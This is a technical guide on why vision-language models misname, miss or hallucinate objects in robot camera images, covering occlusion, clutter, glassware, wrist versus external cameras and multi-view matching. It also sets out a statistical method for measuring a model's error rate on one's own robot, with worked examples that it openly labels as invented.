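A robot needs separate counts of visible and hidden objects, since it can grasp a visible roll but should first check that a hidden one exists. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) presents a specialised counting system, reports separate figures for visible and hidden objects, and includes CAPTURe's photographs in its tests. For robot policies, *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) grades occlusion by comparing the target's visible area with its full area. It also separates cases where the object to be moved is hidden from cases where its destination is hidden. The same area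 comparison would work for grading one's own test pictures.

Occlusion can also cause a model to name objects correctly but get the relation between them wrong, such as reporting that a bowl is on a tray when it is behind the tray. Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, photographed stacks of blocks from the front and the side. In some pictures, a blue block could be resting on the red block in front or on a purple one hidden behind it. The models' descriptions of the two views disagreed on 31% of block placements, and one of the two was always right. At least 15% of the single-view placements were therefore wrong, although the researchers had arranged these scenes to be ambiguous.

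### Crowded scenes and lists that stop early

In a crowded picture, each object gets only a few image tokens. If forty items fill half of a frame with 390 tokens, each gets about five, and many of those also cover part of a neighbour. The language model also becomes likely to end a list after eight or ten items, because people who describe a photograph usually mention only a handful of things.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with scenes of 6 to 100 numbered blocks. In the version that demands least of the VLM, the model only describes the stacks in each view, and ordinary software combines the views and plans how to turn one arrangement into another. The plan works only if the descriptions of both arrangements are complete and correct. The share of working plans was:

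| Blocks | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-122B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 86% | 51% | 100% |
| 20 | 22% | 6% | 100% |
| 40 | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

The fall at 20 blocks is less severe than it looks. Two arrangements of 20 blocks contain 40 placements, so if errors were independent, a model that got 96.3% of placements right would produce a working plan only about 22% of the time. At 100 blocks, however, the open models left out most of the scene, even though they had received the full list of blocks in advance. Gemma's reported placements were 92.3% correct but covered only 9.7% of the scene, and Qwen's were 77.1% correct and covered 5.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 98.9% of the placements.

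Checking whether each item on Gemma's list was in the scene would have turned up almost no errors. Missed objects show up only when the checker goes through the objects in the scene and looks for each one on the list.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that as blocks were added in this test, each one covered fewer pixels and its number became harder to read. Small size may explain a good part of the loss. Few kitchen counters hold 100 things, but a drawer of cutlery or a rack of sample tubes can come close.

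Counting is unreliable in dense scenes even when nothing covers the objects. The CAPTURe photographs contain 61 objects on average, and GPT-4o's error on the uncovered photographs was 13.3%, which corresponds to counting about 24% too few or 31% too many. CountGD, a model trained specifically to count, had an error of only 3.2% on a subset of the photographs. Wrong answers also tend to be familiar quantities. In simple drawn scenes with a black box, GPT-4o gave 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, and two open models favoured 5 and 10. A model that reports exactly a dozen eggs may be giving the usual number in an egg box instead of counting them.

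### The odd one out in a row

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, introduced a test called ROPE. They drew boxes around five objects in a photograph and asked models to name all five from a list of 50 classes, either in one answer or with a separate question for each. On pictures from outside the models' known training sets, two of them scored as follows:

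| Five objects | LLaVA-34B, together | LLaVA-34B, separately | GPT-4o, together | GPT-4o, separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of one kind | 79.4% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| All different | 17.7% | 30.8% | 54.5% | 53.7% |

LLaVA-34B scored 13 points lower when asked about different objects together instead of one at a time, but GPT-4o's score did not drop. GPT-4o still scored about 25 points lower on mixed objects than on objects of the same type. This gap was the same when it named the objects one at a time, so the objects in the mixed set were probably harder to recognise.

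The most worrying errors occurred when one object in a row differed from the rest. The researchers gave smaller and larger LLaVA models the correct names of four objects of the same kind and asked them to name the odd one. Accuracy on that fifth object fell almost to zero, and nearly all the wrong answers repeated the name of the first four. When the researchers asked about the odd object on its own, accuracy was 23%. A robot using such a model could mistake a tin of paint for tomatoes if it stood beside four tins of tomatoes.

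Nearby objects can also influence how a model names an object, even without any repetition. In one of ROPE's examples, GPT-4V called a whisk beside a knife a fork when it had to name several objects, but it found the whisk when asked about it directly. Models may also mix up the colours and states of neighbouring objects, such as which of two jars is open. ROPE scores only names, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

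Chen and colleagues also found that LLaVA-13B made more errors in pictures with many kinds of object, and slightly more on objects away from the centre. Fan and colleagues found that several models instead did a little better near the edges. Both effects of position on naming were small, so moving an object to the middle of the frame probably won't help much by itself.

These are old models, and GPT-4o's results suggest that stronger ones handle several objects better. A bin of mixed parts remains a hard case because the parts lie at odd angles, cover each other and look alike. RoboVista's pictures include such bins, but its misidentification counts don't separate these three causes.

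### Laboratory glassware and identical containers

A clear flask has little colour or texture, so its image consists mostly of highlights along the edges and a distorted view of whatever is behind it. If a blue cap is behind an empty flask, the flask can appear to hold blue liquid. An empty beaker against a white bench may show little more than a faint rim. Models are therefore likely to miss clear glassware or misjudge how full it is, and a wine glass on a drying rack at home presents the same problem. Many depth cameras are also unreliable on glass, because their light passes through it or bends in it.

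The tests above don't give an error rate for glass. V2R-Bench and the block scenes contain only opaque objects, and the main results of CAPTURe and ROPE are averages over many kinds of object.

Laboratories also use rows of identical containers. If a shelf holds three bottles of ethanol and one of acetone, "bottle" is correct for all four, and a model can tell them apart only by their labels. The camera may be too far away to show the lettering, or the label may face the wall. A model that has just produced "ethanol" three times may well produce it again, as the LLaVA models did with object names. Context doesn't help prevent a model from misreading "0.1 M" as "1.0 M", since both are ordinary concentrations. Many bench cameras point straight down, and from that angle a beaker, a jar and a conical flask all look like concentric circles.

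In a laboratory, a robot that pours from the wrong bottle can ruin an experiment or start a dangerous reaction, even when every step of the task appears to succeed. In a kitchen, the same kind of mistake mostly wastes food.

### Matching a symptom to its cause

Researchers have varied several of these causes one at a time. Ollikka and colleagues changed only an object's pose, RotBench changed only the picture's rotation, and CAPTURe changed only whether a black box was present. ROPE compared questions about the same objects asked together and separately. LIBERO-Plus changed only the camera, but it measured movements. The block scenes changed the number of objects and their size in pixels at the same time, and bins of mixed parts combine all of these causes.

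On one's own robot, it is often easy to change one thing and ask again. Each check below should be repeated several times, since a model's answer can change by chance:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that isolates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The name is right from the side and wrong from above | Unusual angle | Turn the object to a familiar pose in the same spot, at about the same size in the frame |
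| Left and right, or standing and lying, are wrong | Rolled camera | Rotate the saved frame upright and ask again |
| The model names a likely object where little or nothing of it is visible | Filling in from context | Remove whatever is in front and compare the answer with what was behind it |
| The listed objects are right, but many are missing | Clutter | Take away half the objects without moving the camera, so that the rest keep their size; if they are still missing, suspect low resolution |
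| The odd item gets its neighbours' name | Repetition within the answer | Ask about that item alone, using the same frame |
| A container disappears or seems to hold the wrong liquid | Transparency | Put a plain card behind it |
| The robot misses its target after the camera moves | Learned movements | Ask a VLM to name the target in the same frame; a correct name points to the policy |

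## Wrist cameras and combining several views

Many robot arms have one camera near the gripper and another on the robot's head or in the room, so the software has to choose which image to give the vision-language model (VLM). The wider view is usually better for listing everything on a counter, because a wrist camera shows only a small patch. The wrist camera is probably better for identifying a single object, reading a printed label or seeing inside a mug. This advice is based mostly on geometry and on tests of robot policies, since hardly anyone has measured how accurately a VLM names the same objects from both positions.

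### What a wrist camera gains and loses

From 25 cm, the 8 cm mug in the earlier examples looks six times as wide as it does from 1.5 m, but the frame also covers less of the scene:

width covered = 2 × distance × tan(field of view ÷ 2)

A camera with a 70-degree lens covers a 2.1 m width of counter at a distance of 1.5 m, 35 cm at 25 cm and only 14 cm at 10 cm. At 10 cm, a mug fills more than half the width of the frame and a kettle next to it is out of view, so the surroundings no longer help to tell the mug from a small plant pot. The picture also gives few clues to size. A 2 cm bottle cap seen from 10 cm looks as big as a 20 cm pan lid seen from 1 m.

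A wrist camera can look into containers. To see any of the bottom of a mug 10 cm deep and 8 cm wide, a camera has to point more than 51 degrees below horizontal, because at shallower angles the near rim blocks the view. A room camera 1.5 m to the side would have to be almost 1.9 m above the mug, whereas a wrist camera only has to move over it.

The gripper often blocks the wrist camera's view. On one set of tasks in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), the most common failure was a closed gripper hiding the object from the camera. The software then rejected correct detections in that part of the image, and its retries failed in the same way. *AWAM* (2026) notes that a bad starting arm position can also hide the needed object. An object held in the gripper blocks even more of the view, so it makes sense to read the scene before the grasp or from another camera.

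Poor focus at short range matters less than one might expect. Many small cameras have a fixed focus. If an object is closer than the distance at which the lens is sharp, each point on it smears across a patch this wide:

smear = lens opening × (1 − distance ÷ focus distance)

A lens with a 1 mm opening, focused at 60 cm, blurs each point on an object 8 cm away to a width of about 0.9 mm. This hardly changes how a mug looks, but it can make small print unreadable. Moving the camera closer makes the blur slightly worse.

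A fisheye lens restores some of the context. *VISTA* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses wrist cameras with a field of view of about 180 degrees, which keep detail in the centre of the picture but heavily compress the edges. The researchers tested five small VLMs on ordinary pictures and on fisheye versions of them, and average scores were 2 to 6 percentage points lower on the fisheye versions. Most of the loss came from two tests in which the model has to point to a place in the image. On the two multiple-choice tests, no model lost more than 3 points. These tests measure spatial judgement, so they show only indirectly how a fisheye lens affects how well models name objects.

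### Comparing wrist and external views

*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing wrist and fixed cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro described the frames of 543 videos of a robot working in simulated kitchens. A language model then checked each description against the simulator's record and flagged any false statement. Its verdicts matched human judgement in 97.5% of 200 examples. All three prompting methods did better with the wrist view than with fixed cameras to the robot's left and right. Schroeder and colleagues think this is because the object or the gripper was sometimes hidden from the fixed cameras.

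This favours the wrist camera for questions about what the hand is doing. The descriptions were statements like "The robot is holding the carrot", and the prompt had already given the task, which usually includes the object's name. The error rate doesn't count objects the model left out, and omissions are the errors a wrist camera is most likely to cause. No published study appears to compare lists of objects from the two camera positions.

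Robot policies also rely heavily on the wrist view. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) erased the objects from one camera's images and left the other camera's images unchanged. Two policies that normally succeeded about 95% of the time still succeeded in 36% to 57% of episodes when the objects were erased from the external view, but in under 3% when they were erased from the wrist view. This is partly due to training, since a policy that has always had a close-up may never have learned to work without one.

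The wrist camera stops helping when the target is outside its view. In *Fisheye-VLA* (2026), a policy with two wrist cameras succeeded in 76% of trials in the normal workspace, 36% in a wider area and 0% in the widest. Adding a front camera raised these figures to 92%, 58% and 14%, but some objects were still outside all three views. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation, where the policy π0.5 succeeded in 82.0% of trials with its usual main and wrist cameras but only 13.1% with narrow wrist cameras alone. Fisheye wrist cameras raised that to 59.4%.

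### Ten tools and ten plastic objects

In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) tested eight open VLMs, the largest with 34 billion parameters, on pictures from a gripper-mounted camera. The arm took one picture of each object from straight above. Software cut the object out of the picture, and each VLM described it in a few words. One set of objects contained ten real tools, such as pliers, a hammer and a multimeter. The other contained ten 3D-printed plastic objects, such as a green hammer and a black wing nut.

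The researchers scored each description against a label that a person had written. These are the average scores for five of the models on two of the metrics (higher is better for CIDEr, and closer to zero is better for GPTScore):

| Model | CIDEr, real | CIDEr, printed | GPTScore, real | GPTScore, printed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (32B) | 1.43 | 0.60 | −4.25 | −4.23 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1.26 | 0.80 | −5.46 | −6.34 |
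| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | 1.19 | 0.90 | −8.69 | −8.35 |
| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 0.94 | 0.13 | −3.53 | −4.44 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (34B) | 0.32 | 0.16 | −3.79 | −5.52 |

CIDEr fell for all eight models, and some individual errors were extreme. Mistral 3.1 described the black wing nut as a dark brown chocolate with a light brown filling, and LLaVA 1.6 described a black bolt as "a firearm with a dark finish and a visible barrel, grip".

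Cropping the image to the object may have contributed to these errors. When a bolt fills the whole picture, nothing shows that it is a few centimetres long, and the model can't see the table or the other hardware around it.

### How the caption scores work

CIDEr measures how much of the wording two captions share. It compares their single words, then their two-word, three-word and four-word sequences, and gives more weight to rare ones. Each comparison produces a similarity s between 0 and 1, and the score is

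CIDEr = 10 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) ÷ 4

The usual version also lowers the score when the captions differ in length. Qwen's caption for the tweezers, "metal tweezers", matched the label exactly but scored 5.00 rather than 10, because a two-word caption has no three-word or four-word sequences.

CIDEr also depends on word order. One of the printed labels is "plastic green hammer". A model that answers "green plastic hammer", which is more natural English, matches all three words but no two- or three-word sequence. By the formula, that answer scores 2.5, while an exact match would score 7.5. All ten printed labels put "plastic" before the colour, so some of the drop in CIDEr may come from phrasing.

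CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how closely the caption matches the picture, without using the human label. Every model averaged between 0.28 and 0.32 on both sets, so the scores barely differed. A caption that gets the colour and rough shape right can probably score fairly well even if it names the object incorrectly, and CLIP may not recognise a plastic bolt any better than the VLM does.

GPTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the caption given the human label, without using the picture. The firearm caption scored −3.86, better than Qwen's average on real tools. Tavella and colleagues conclude that the metric rewarded fluent, detailed wording. One likely reason is that once a caption contains "firearm", words like "barrel" and "grip" become easy to predict, which raises the caption's average probability. The model rankings support this conclusion, since on real tools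 Llama 3.2 and LLaVA 1.6 had the two lowest CIDEr scores of the eight models but the second and third best GPTScores.

None of these metrics gives the share of objects that a model named correctly, which is the figure a robot's operator needs.

### Whether the plastic caused the drop

Tavella and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely heavily on surface features such as texture and material. That is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it.

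The sets are small and the scores vary widely. Qwen's standard deviation across the ten real tools was 1.83, larger than its average score. Its drop of 0.83 on the printed objects is only about 1.3 times the standard error, so it could easily be chance. Without the exact match on the tweezers, Qwen's average on the other nine real tools is about 1.03, and the gap to the printed objects roughly halves. BLIP-2's drop is about three standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. The agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them described the same twenty objects. On ROUGE, a simpler measure of shared words, four of the models scored higher on the printed set.

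The printed and real sets also contain different objects. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, while the real set has none. Only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appear in both. The chocolate, the firearm and the "electronic component with pins" were all mistaken descriptions of printed fasteners. A real steel wing nut, cut out of its picture and enlarged, might have produced similar mistakes.

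The study shows that open VLMs can badly misidentify small, plain objects in a clear overhead picture. The drop doesn't measure how a wrist camera affects accuracy, because the camera was in the same position for both sets. Measuring that would require pictures of the same objects from a second camera.

### Describing an object from several angles

In a follow-up, *More Views, More Problems?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026) moved the wrist camera to positions on a dome around each object. They compared the overhead view with three ways of using the other views, mainly with Qwen 2.5 VL and GPT-4.1.

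Picking the best view of each object improved Qwen's scores on up to 70% of the real objects. In one case the overhead view produced "metal tongs" and a better angle produced "metal tweezers". But the researchers chose the best view by scoring every caption against the human label. A working robot doesn't have that label, so the result shows that better captions were often available, but not that a robot could identify them. Picking the highest of many scores also produces gains by luck. If an overhead view and nine others gave captions of purely random quality, the best of the nine would beat the overhead view 90% of the time.

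The average score over all the views was often lower than the overhead view's score. This method averages the scores without combining the captions, so the result means that a randomly chosen angle tends to be worse than the overhead view.

GPT-4.1 merged the captions from all the views into a single description. This refined "red and yellow pliers" into "insulated combination pliers", but it also mislabeled a printed wing nut as a "Black three-blade boat propeller". On the printed objects, the merged captions often scored worse than captions from the overhead view alone.

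Combining views by majority vote can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model names an object from each of five views, always giving either the right name or one particular wrong name, and its errors are independent. If it is right 70% of the time on each view, the majority is right 84% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 16%. Real errors are less independent because the same model is naming the same odd object, so extra views should help less than the 84% suggests. A second view helps a robot most when the first lacks something specific, such as a label that faces the wall.

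### Matching objects between cameras

VLMs are poor at telling whether two camera views show the same object. For example, when the head and wrist cameras each show a yellow pepper, a merged list of objects should contain one pepper if it is the same one in both views, and two otherwise.

*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 five-option questions about images that several robot cameras took at the same moment. In the matching task, a box marks an object in one view, and the model must choose which coloured box marks the same object in the other views.

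| | All eight tasks | Matching an object across views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.3% | 20.5% |
| Random choice | 19.7% | 17.8% |

GPT-5 was only about 11 points above chance on matching. Models can make errors even when they name the object correctly. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised a yellow pepper but chose the wrong one out of several. Feng and colleagues also found that GPT-5 sometimes assumed every object was visible from every camera. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

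About a quarter of the matching questions have "none of the boxes" as the right answer. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues removed the correct option from seven of the eight tasks and added "none of the above". GPT-5 chose it 13.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 0.6%. If a robot uses one of these models to find the mug from the head view in the wrist view, the model will therefore usually give a location even when the mug is out of frame.

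Extra views helped with some questions. Feng and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with only the head camera or one fixed camera. GPT-5's accuracy at judging which object was closest to the gripper rose from 36.3% with one view to 55.2% with several. On the other three tasks, its accuracy rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not improve on the distance task.

When the cameras' positions are known, geometry is a safer way to match objects between images than relying on the VLM. With a depth reading, software can calculate where a point in one image should appear in the other, so the VLM only has to name what is there.

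### Mixing up the views

A model given two images can also answer from the wrong one. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVH-Bench to measure this, using 4,800 questions about pairs of images. The images show people doing everyday activities, filmed from first-person and outside cameras, and contain no robots. Some questions test whether the model confuses two people or objects. Others ask about a detail that differs between the views, such as which way a watering can points in view 1.

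The yes-or-no questions come in sets of four, two with the answer yes and two with the answer no. On questions about a particular view, GPT-4o answered 68.9% of individual questions correctly but got all four right in 23.4% of sets. If errors were independent, 68.9% accuracy would give 22.5% of sets fully correct, so the low figure mostly reflects the accumulation of individual errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, with 71.0% of questions and 28.1% of sets correct. In nearly three-quarters of GPT-4o's errors on these questions, it answered yes when the correct answer was no.

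These scores don't show how many errors would remain if the model saw only the relevant image. Still, a question about one camera's view doesn't need the other image, and leaving it out keeps the model from confusing the two.

### Replacing the wrist camera with a crop

Adding a camera has helped some robot policies and hurt others. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), wrist images raised a vision-only policy's success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points on three tasks. In *SEVO* (2026), adding a wrist camera lowered one policy's success rate from 79% to 12% and another's from 90% to 86%. That camera sat so close to the gripper that it couldn't show how far away the bottle was. *Eye, Robot* (2025) found that a policy with wrist and external cameras followed its target less well than one with only the wrist camera, although the two-camera version also received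 smaller images.

*FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) removes the wrist camera and gets the close-up by cropping the image from an external camera. That camera records 1,280 by 720 pixels, but the policy's image encoder takes only 224 by 224. Resizing the whole frame shrinks an object 60 pixels wide to about 10 pixels. If the frame is first cropped to a 300-pixel square around the object, the object is about 45 pixels wide after resizing. FoveaVLA predicts where the gripper will work next and receives a crop of that area alongside the full frame, plus depth images of both.

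The researchers compared versions of the policy π0.5 in 48 real trials each:

| Input | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Wrist and external cameras | 52.1% |
| Two external cameras, full frames only | 25.0% |
| Two external cameras, with crops | 66.7% |
| One external camera, with depth but no crops | 6.3% |
| One external camera, with crops but no depth | 20.8% |
| One external camera, with crops and depth | 70.8% |
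| Two external cameras, with crops and depth | 77.1% |

The full FoveaVLA systems outperformed the wrist-camera version only on harder tasks. All of them succeeded every time at simple picking and placing. With distracting objects on the table, the wrist-camera version succeeded in 25.0% of trials and the single-camera FoveaVLA in 58.3%. Each kind of task had only 12 trials, so these figures are rough. Chen and colleagues suggest that π0.5 missed targets outside the wrist view because almost none of its attention went to the external image.

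An uncropped wide view can be unhelpful. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) found that policies given the full head-camera image failed in ways consistent with too much background in the view, while a cropped head view sometimes helped to locate the target.

These results are for policies, which must locate the gripper relative to the object as well as identify the object. A VLM would get the same gain in pixels, though. If an external camera records more detail than the model's input keeps, sending the full frame and a crop of the object gives the model context and a close-up without moving the arm.

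## Measuring the error rate on your own robot

Published scores can't show how often a VLM misreads a particular robot's images, because the error rate depends on the camera, the rooms, the prompt and the model version. A small team can measure it with a phone, about 200 saved frames and two people to label them. This probably takes several days. The results in the worked examples below are invented.

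### Choosing the frames

Every time the robot queries the VLM, its software should save the exact image it sends (after any resizing and compression), the prompt, the answer and the model version. A frame exported later from a video log isn't quite the same image. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, saved the same photos as JPEGs at three quality levels. A small image classifier got about 54% right at every level, but for 7.6% of the photos it was right at one level and wrong at another. VLMs are probably less sensitive than that classifier, but saving the original image takes almost no effort.

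The test frames should come from the moments when the robot queries the model. If the robot stops before each query, frames from random moments would include motion blur that the model's real inputs don't have. Posed test pictures would lack the blur that appears when the robot queries while driving.

A purely random sample may contain few difficult frames, so it helps to group the saved frames by room, camera, motion and clutter, then draw some from every group. *CANINE* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, similarly drew 100 frames from the beginning, middle and end of episodes. Four rooms, two cameras and two levels each of motion and clutter make 32 groups, so 200 frames allow only about six per group. That covers every condition but is far too few to estimate a separate error rate for each.

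If difficult frames make up a larger share of the sample than of normal use, the overall error rate needs to be weighted by how often each kind of frame occurs in normal use. Suppose the robot is moving during 10% of its queries, but half of the sampled frames show it moving. If the model hallucinates an object in 12% of the moving frames and 4% of the still ones, the unweighted rate is 8%. The rate in normal use is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4%, or 4.8%.

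### Labelling the objects

Two people should label each frame independently, and the order of the steps matters:

1. Look at the robot's frame alone and list every object in it.
2. Look at the real scene, or a sharper photograph of it, and correct the list.
3. Go back to the frame and mark the objects that no person could identify from it.
4. Compare the two lists and settle the differences. Mark anything that remains unsettled as ambiguous.

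Someone who already knows there is a mug will see a mug in a white smear, so the frame should be viewed before the sharper photograph. Step 3 has the same problem, and a colleague who hasn't seen the scene can help with doubtful objects. To get the sharper photographs, somebody needs to follow the robot with a phone on sampling days and photograph each scene before anything moves.

Published protocols support most of these steps. In Neuhaus and Hein's RePOPE study, two labellers reached a consensus on each object and could choose "ambiguous" for cases such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. *RoboGaze* (2026), which had people annotate computer-generated robot videos, was stricter. Two annotators labelled each clip from scratch, and a senior annotator merged their work under written rules. No annotator saw a model's output. All the annotators first practised on 30 clips, and the researchers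 fixed the rules before the main round. A small team can copy this by practising on 20 frames that it won't use in the test.

Labellers should record what the model got wrong but not why, because they may not agree on the cause. In *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), three annotators assigned causes, such as poor visual evidence or reliance on what is usually true, to 200 model answers. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

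The annotators in *CANINE* described 50 frames in about an hour. Listing every object on a crowded counter takes longer. At four minutes per frame, 200 frames would take each annotator about 13 hours.

### Asking the model

The team then questions the model about each frame in two ways, using the robot's own model settings:

- For the free description, use exactly the prompt that the robot uses.
- For the yes-or-no questions, ask about three objects that are in the frame and three that are absent but typical of the room. The labels from other frames of the same room are a good source of absent objects. Ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence it.

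A task proposer would receive the free description, and the yes-or-no answers help explain what it leaves out. If the description omits the mug but the model answers yes to "is there a mug?", the image probably contains enough information and the prompt is more likely the problem. This holds only if the model rarely answers yes about absent objects, so the team should report the model's error rates on present and absent objects separately, as with POPE.

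Sending the same questions with a plain grey picture shows how many of the answers the model would give without seeing the real one. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, models gave the same answer to the blank picture as to the real one in 37.6% to 96.5% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. A model that reports an object in the grey picture is guessing, but a matching answer doesn't prove that it ignored the real picture.

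Answers can also change from one run to the next. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking every question twice lowers the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times lowers it by half. More repeats can't lower it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test, so repeats can't replace extra frames. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, just to get steadier scores, because that can also shift the average score.

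### Counting the three kinds of error

The team should write down its counting rules before anyone reads the model's answers:

- *Synonyms.* "Cup" can count as correct for a mug. "Bottle" for dish soap is vague but true, and whether it counts should depend on whether the robot might pour from it.
- *Misidentified objects.* A wrong name that clearly refers to a visible object counts as one error.
- *Numbers.* If the model reports two mugs and there is one, the second is hallucinated.
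- *Passing mentions.* A word counts only if the model is saying that the object is there.

The last rule is hard to automate. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, the October 2026 study, describes several errors in automatic word matching. CHAIR counts "orange" as the fruit when the model uses it for the colour. It also counts people as hallucinated when a caption calls an empty park a great place for people. A simple search for "table" will also match "tablecloth". With only 200 frames, people can grade every answer by hand.

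Suppose the labellers find 1,200 objects that a person could identify from the frames, and the model reports 950 objects:

| | Count | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 870 | 72.5% of identifiable objects |
| Misidentified | 66 | 5.5% of identifiable objects |
| Missed | 264 | 22% of identifiable objects |
| Hallucinated | 14, in 12 frames | 1.5% of reported objects, 6% of frames |

The same 14 hallucinated objects can give an error rate of 1.5% or 6%, depending on the denominator, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its denominator is given. If the robot proposes a task from each frame, the rate per frame is probably more useful.

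The labellers also found 150 objects that nobody could identify from the frames. If the model names none of them, it has missed 414 of 1,350 objects, or 31%. The 22% figure covers only the model's errors, while the 31% also includes objects that the camera didn't record clearly enough to identify. A better model could lower the 22%, but it couldn't recover those objects.

### How precise the rate is

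Hallucinations in 12 of 200 frames give a rate of 6%, but another 200 frames would give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of frames and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 200, the range is about 3.5% to 10.2%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.7% to 9.3%. It is unreliable when errors are rare, and with no errors it gives a range of zero width.

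If a model makes no errors in 300 frames, its true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 frames in a row without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after n frames without an error is roughly 3 ÷ n.

Both calculations assume independent frames, and frames from the same episode usually aren't independent. If the model takes a sponge for a banana once, it will probably do so again two seconds later. With m frames per episode and a correlation of ρ between the errors in them, the sample is worth

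n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent frames. With ten frames per episode and a correlation of 0.5, 200 frames are worth 200 ÷ 5.5, or about 36. The range for a 6% rate then widens to about 2% to 19%. A team that labelled one frame from each of 36 episodes would learn about as much for less than a fifth of the work, so it is better to take one frame per episode whenever there are enough episodes.

Errors can cluster just as strongly in tests of language models. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times the usual one. Miller's formula estimates this effect from the scores, without guessing the correlation. *evalci* (2026) is a standalone Python library that does these calculations, including comparisons between two models on the same clustered questions.

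### Photographing the same scenes with a phone

The error rate doesn't show whether the robot's camera causes the errors. To find out, the team can photograph the same scenes with a phone and ask the model the same question about both pictures. While the robot stands still, someone should hold the phone right beside its lens and point it the same way, without moving closer or aiming at anything, then crop the picture to the area that the robot's camera covers. The team should take both pictures within a minute or so, before the light changes. The question should be about one object per scene, chosen in advance.

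The published PairCams collection follows nearly the same design. For *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, to study how much the type of camera affects an image encoder. In a larger set of online photographs, they found the ten pictures that one version of CLIP ranked as most similar to a given picture. On average, 70% of these came from the same type of camera, phone or non-phone, compared with 53% for the least affected encoder. A phone is therefore not a neutral reference, and its processing may suit VLMs because they have probably learned from many phone pictures.

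Suppose the team photographs 200 scenes:

| | Phone picture read correctly | Phone picture misread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot picture read correctly | 150 | 8 |
| Robot picture misread | 30 | 12 |

The model is right on 90% of the phone pictures and 79% of the robot pictures. McNemar's test uses only the 38 scenes on which the two cameras led to different results:

(30 − 8)² ÷ (30 + 8) = 12.7

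If the camera made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.7 or more would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The camera therefore almost certainly matters here. The estimated loss is 11 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 5 to 17.

Some of the 38 disagreements are noise. Cidon and colleagues fixed five phones to a mount and had them photograph the same pictures on a screen. The classifier's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for about 15% of the pictures it was right with one phone and wrong with another. When one phone took two shots a second apart, without being touched, the classifier labelled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". Taking two pictures with each camera shows how often the answer changes between shots. Random changes should fall about equally on both sides, so they don't bias the test,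 but they make a real difference harder to detect.

Miller's sample-size formula gives a rough number of scenes needed. If results from the two cameras differ on 19% of scenes, as they do here, detecting a 10-point loss four times out of five takes about 140 scenes, and detecting a 5-point loss as reliably takes about 590. Comparing answers scene by scene helps, and averaging several answers to each question helps more. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the two together can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing overall averages can.

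Shrinking the phone picture to the robot camera's pixel dimensions and asking again shows how much of a loss in accuracy comes from resolution. A third picture, framed as someone would frame it for posting online, shows how much the robot's position and angle matter. Together, these pictures provide a small version of the missing comparison between web photographs and robot frames.

Close-up phone pictures need more care. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) found that pictures from an iPhone and a RealSense D405, a common wrist camera, looked similar at long range, but the iPhone was out of focus close up. In a wrist-camera test, a blurred phone picture could make the robot's camera look better than it is.

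If the camera turns out to matter, the next step is to change one setting at a time. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) uses a dark room built for this, with two controllable lamps and a camera facing a screen. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the resulting test sets, which include every scene under 27 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and lens opening. A robot team could learn a lot from 20 scenes at three exposure times.

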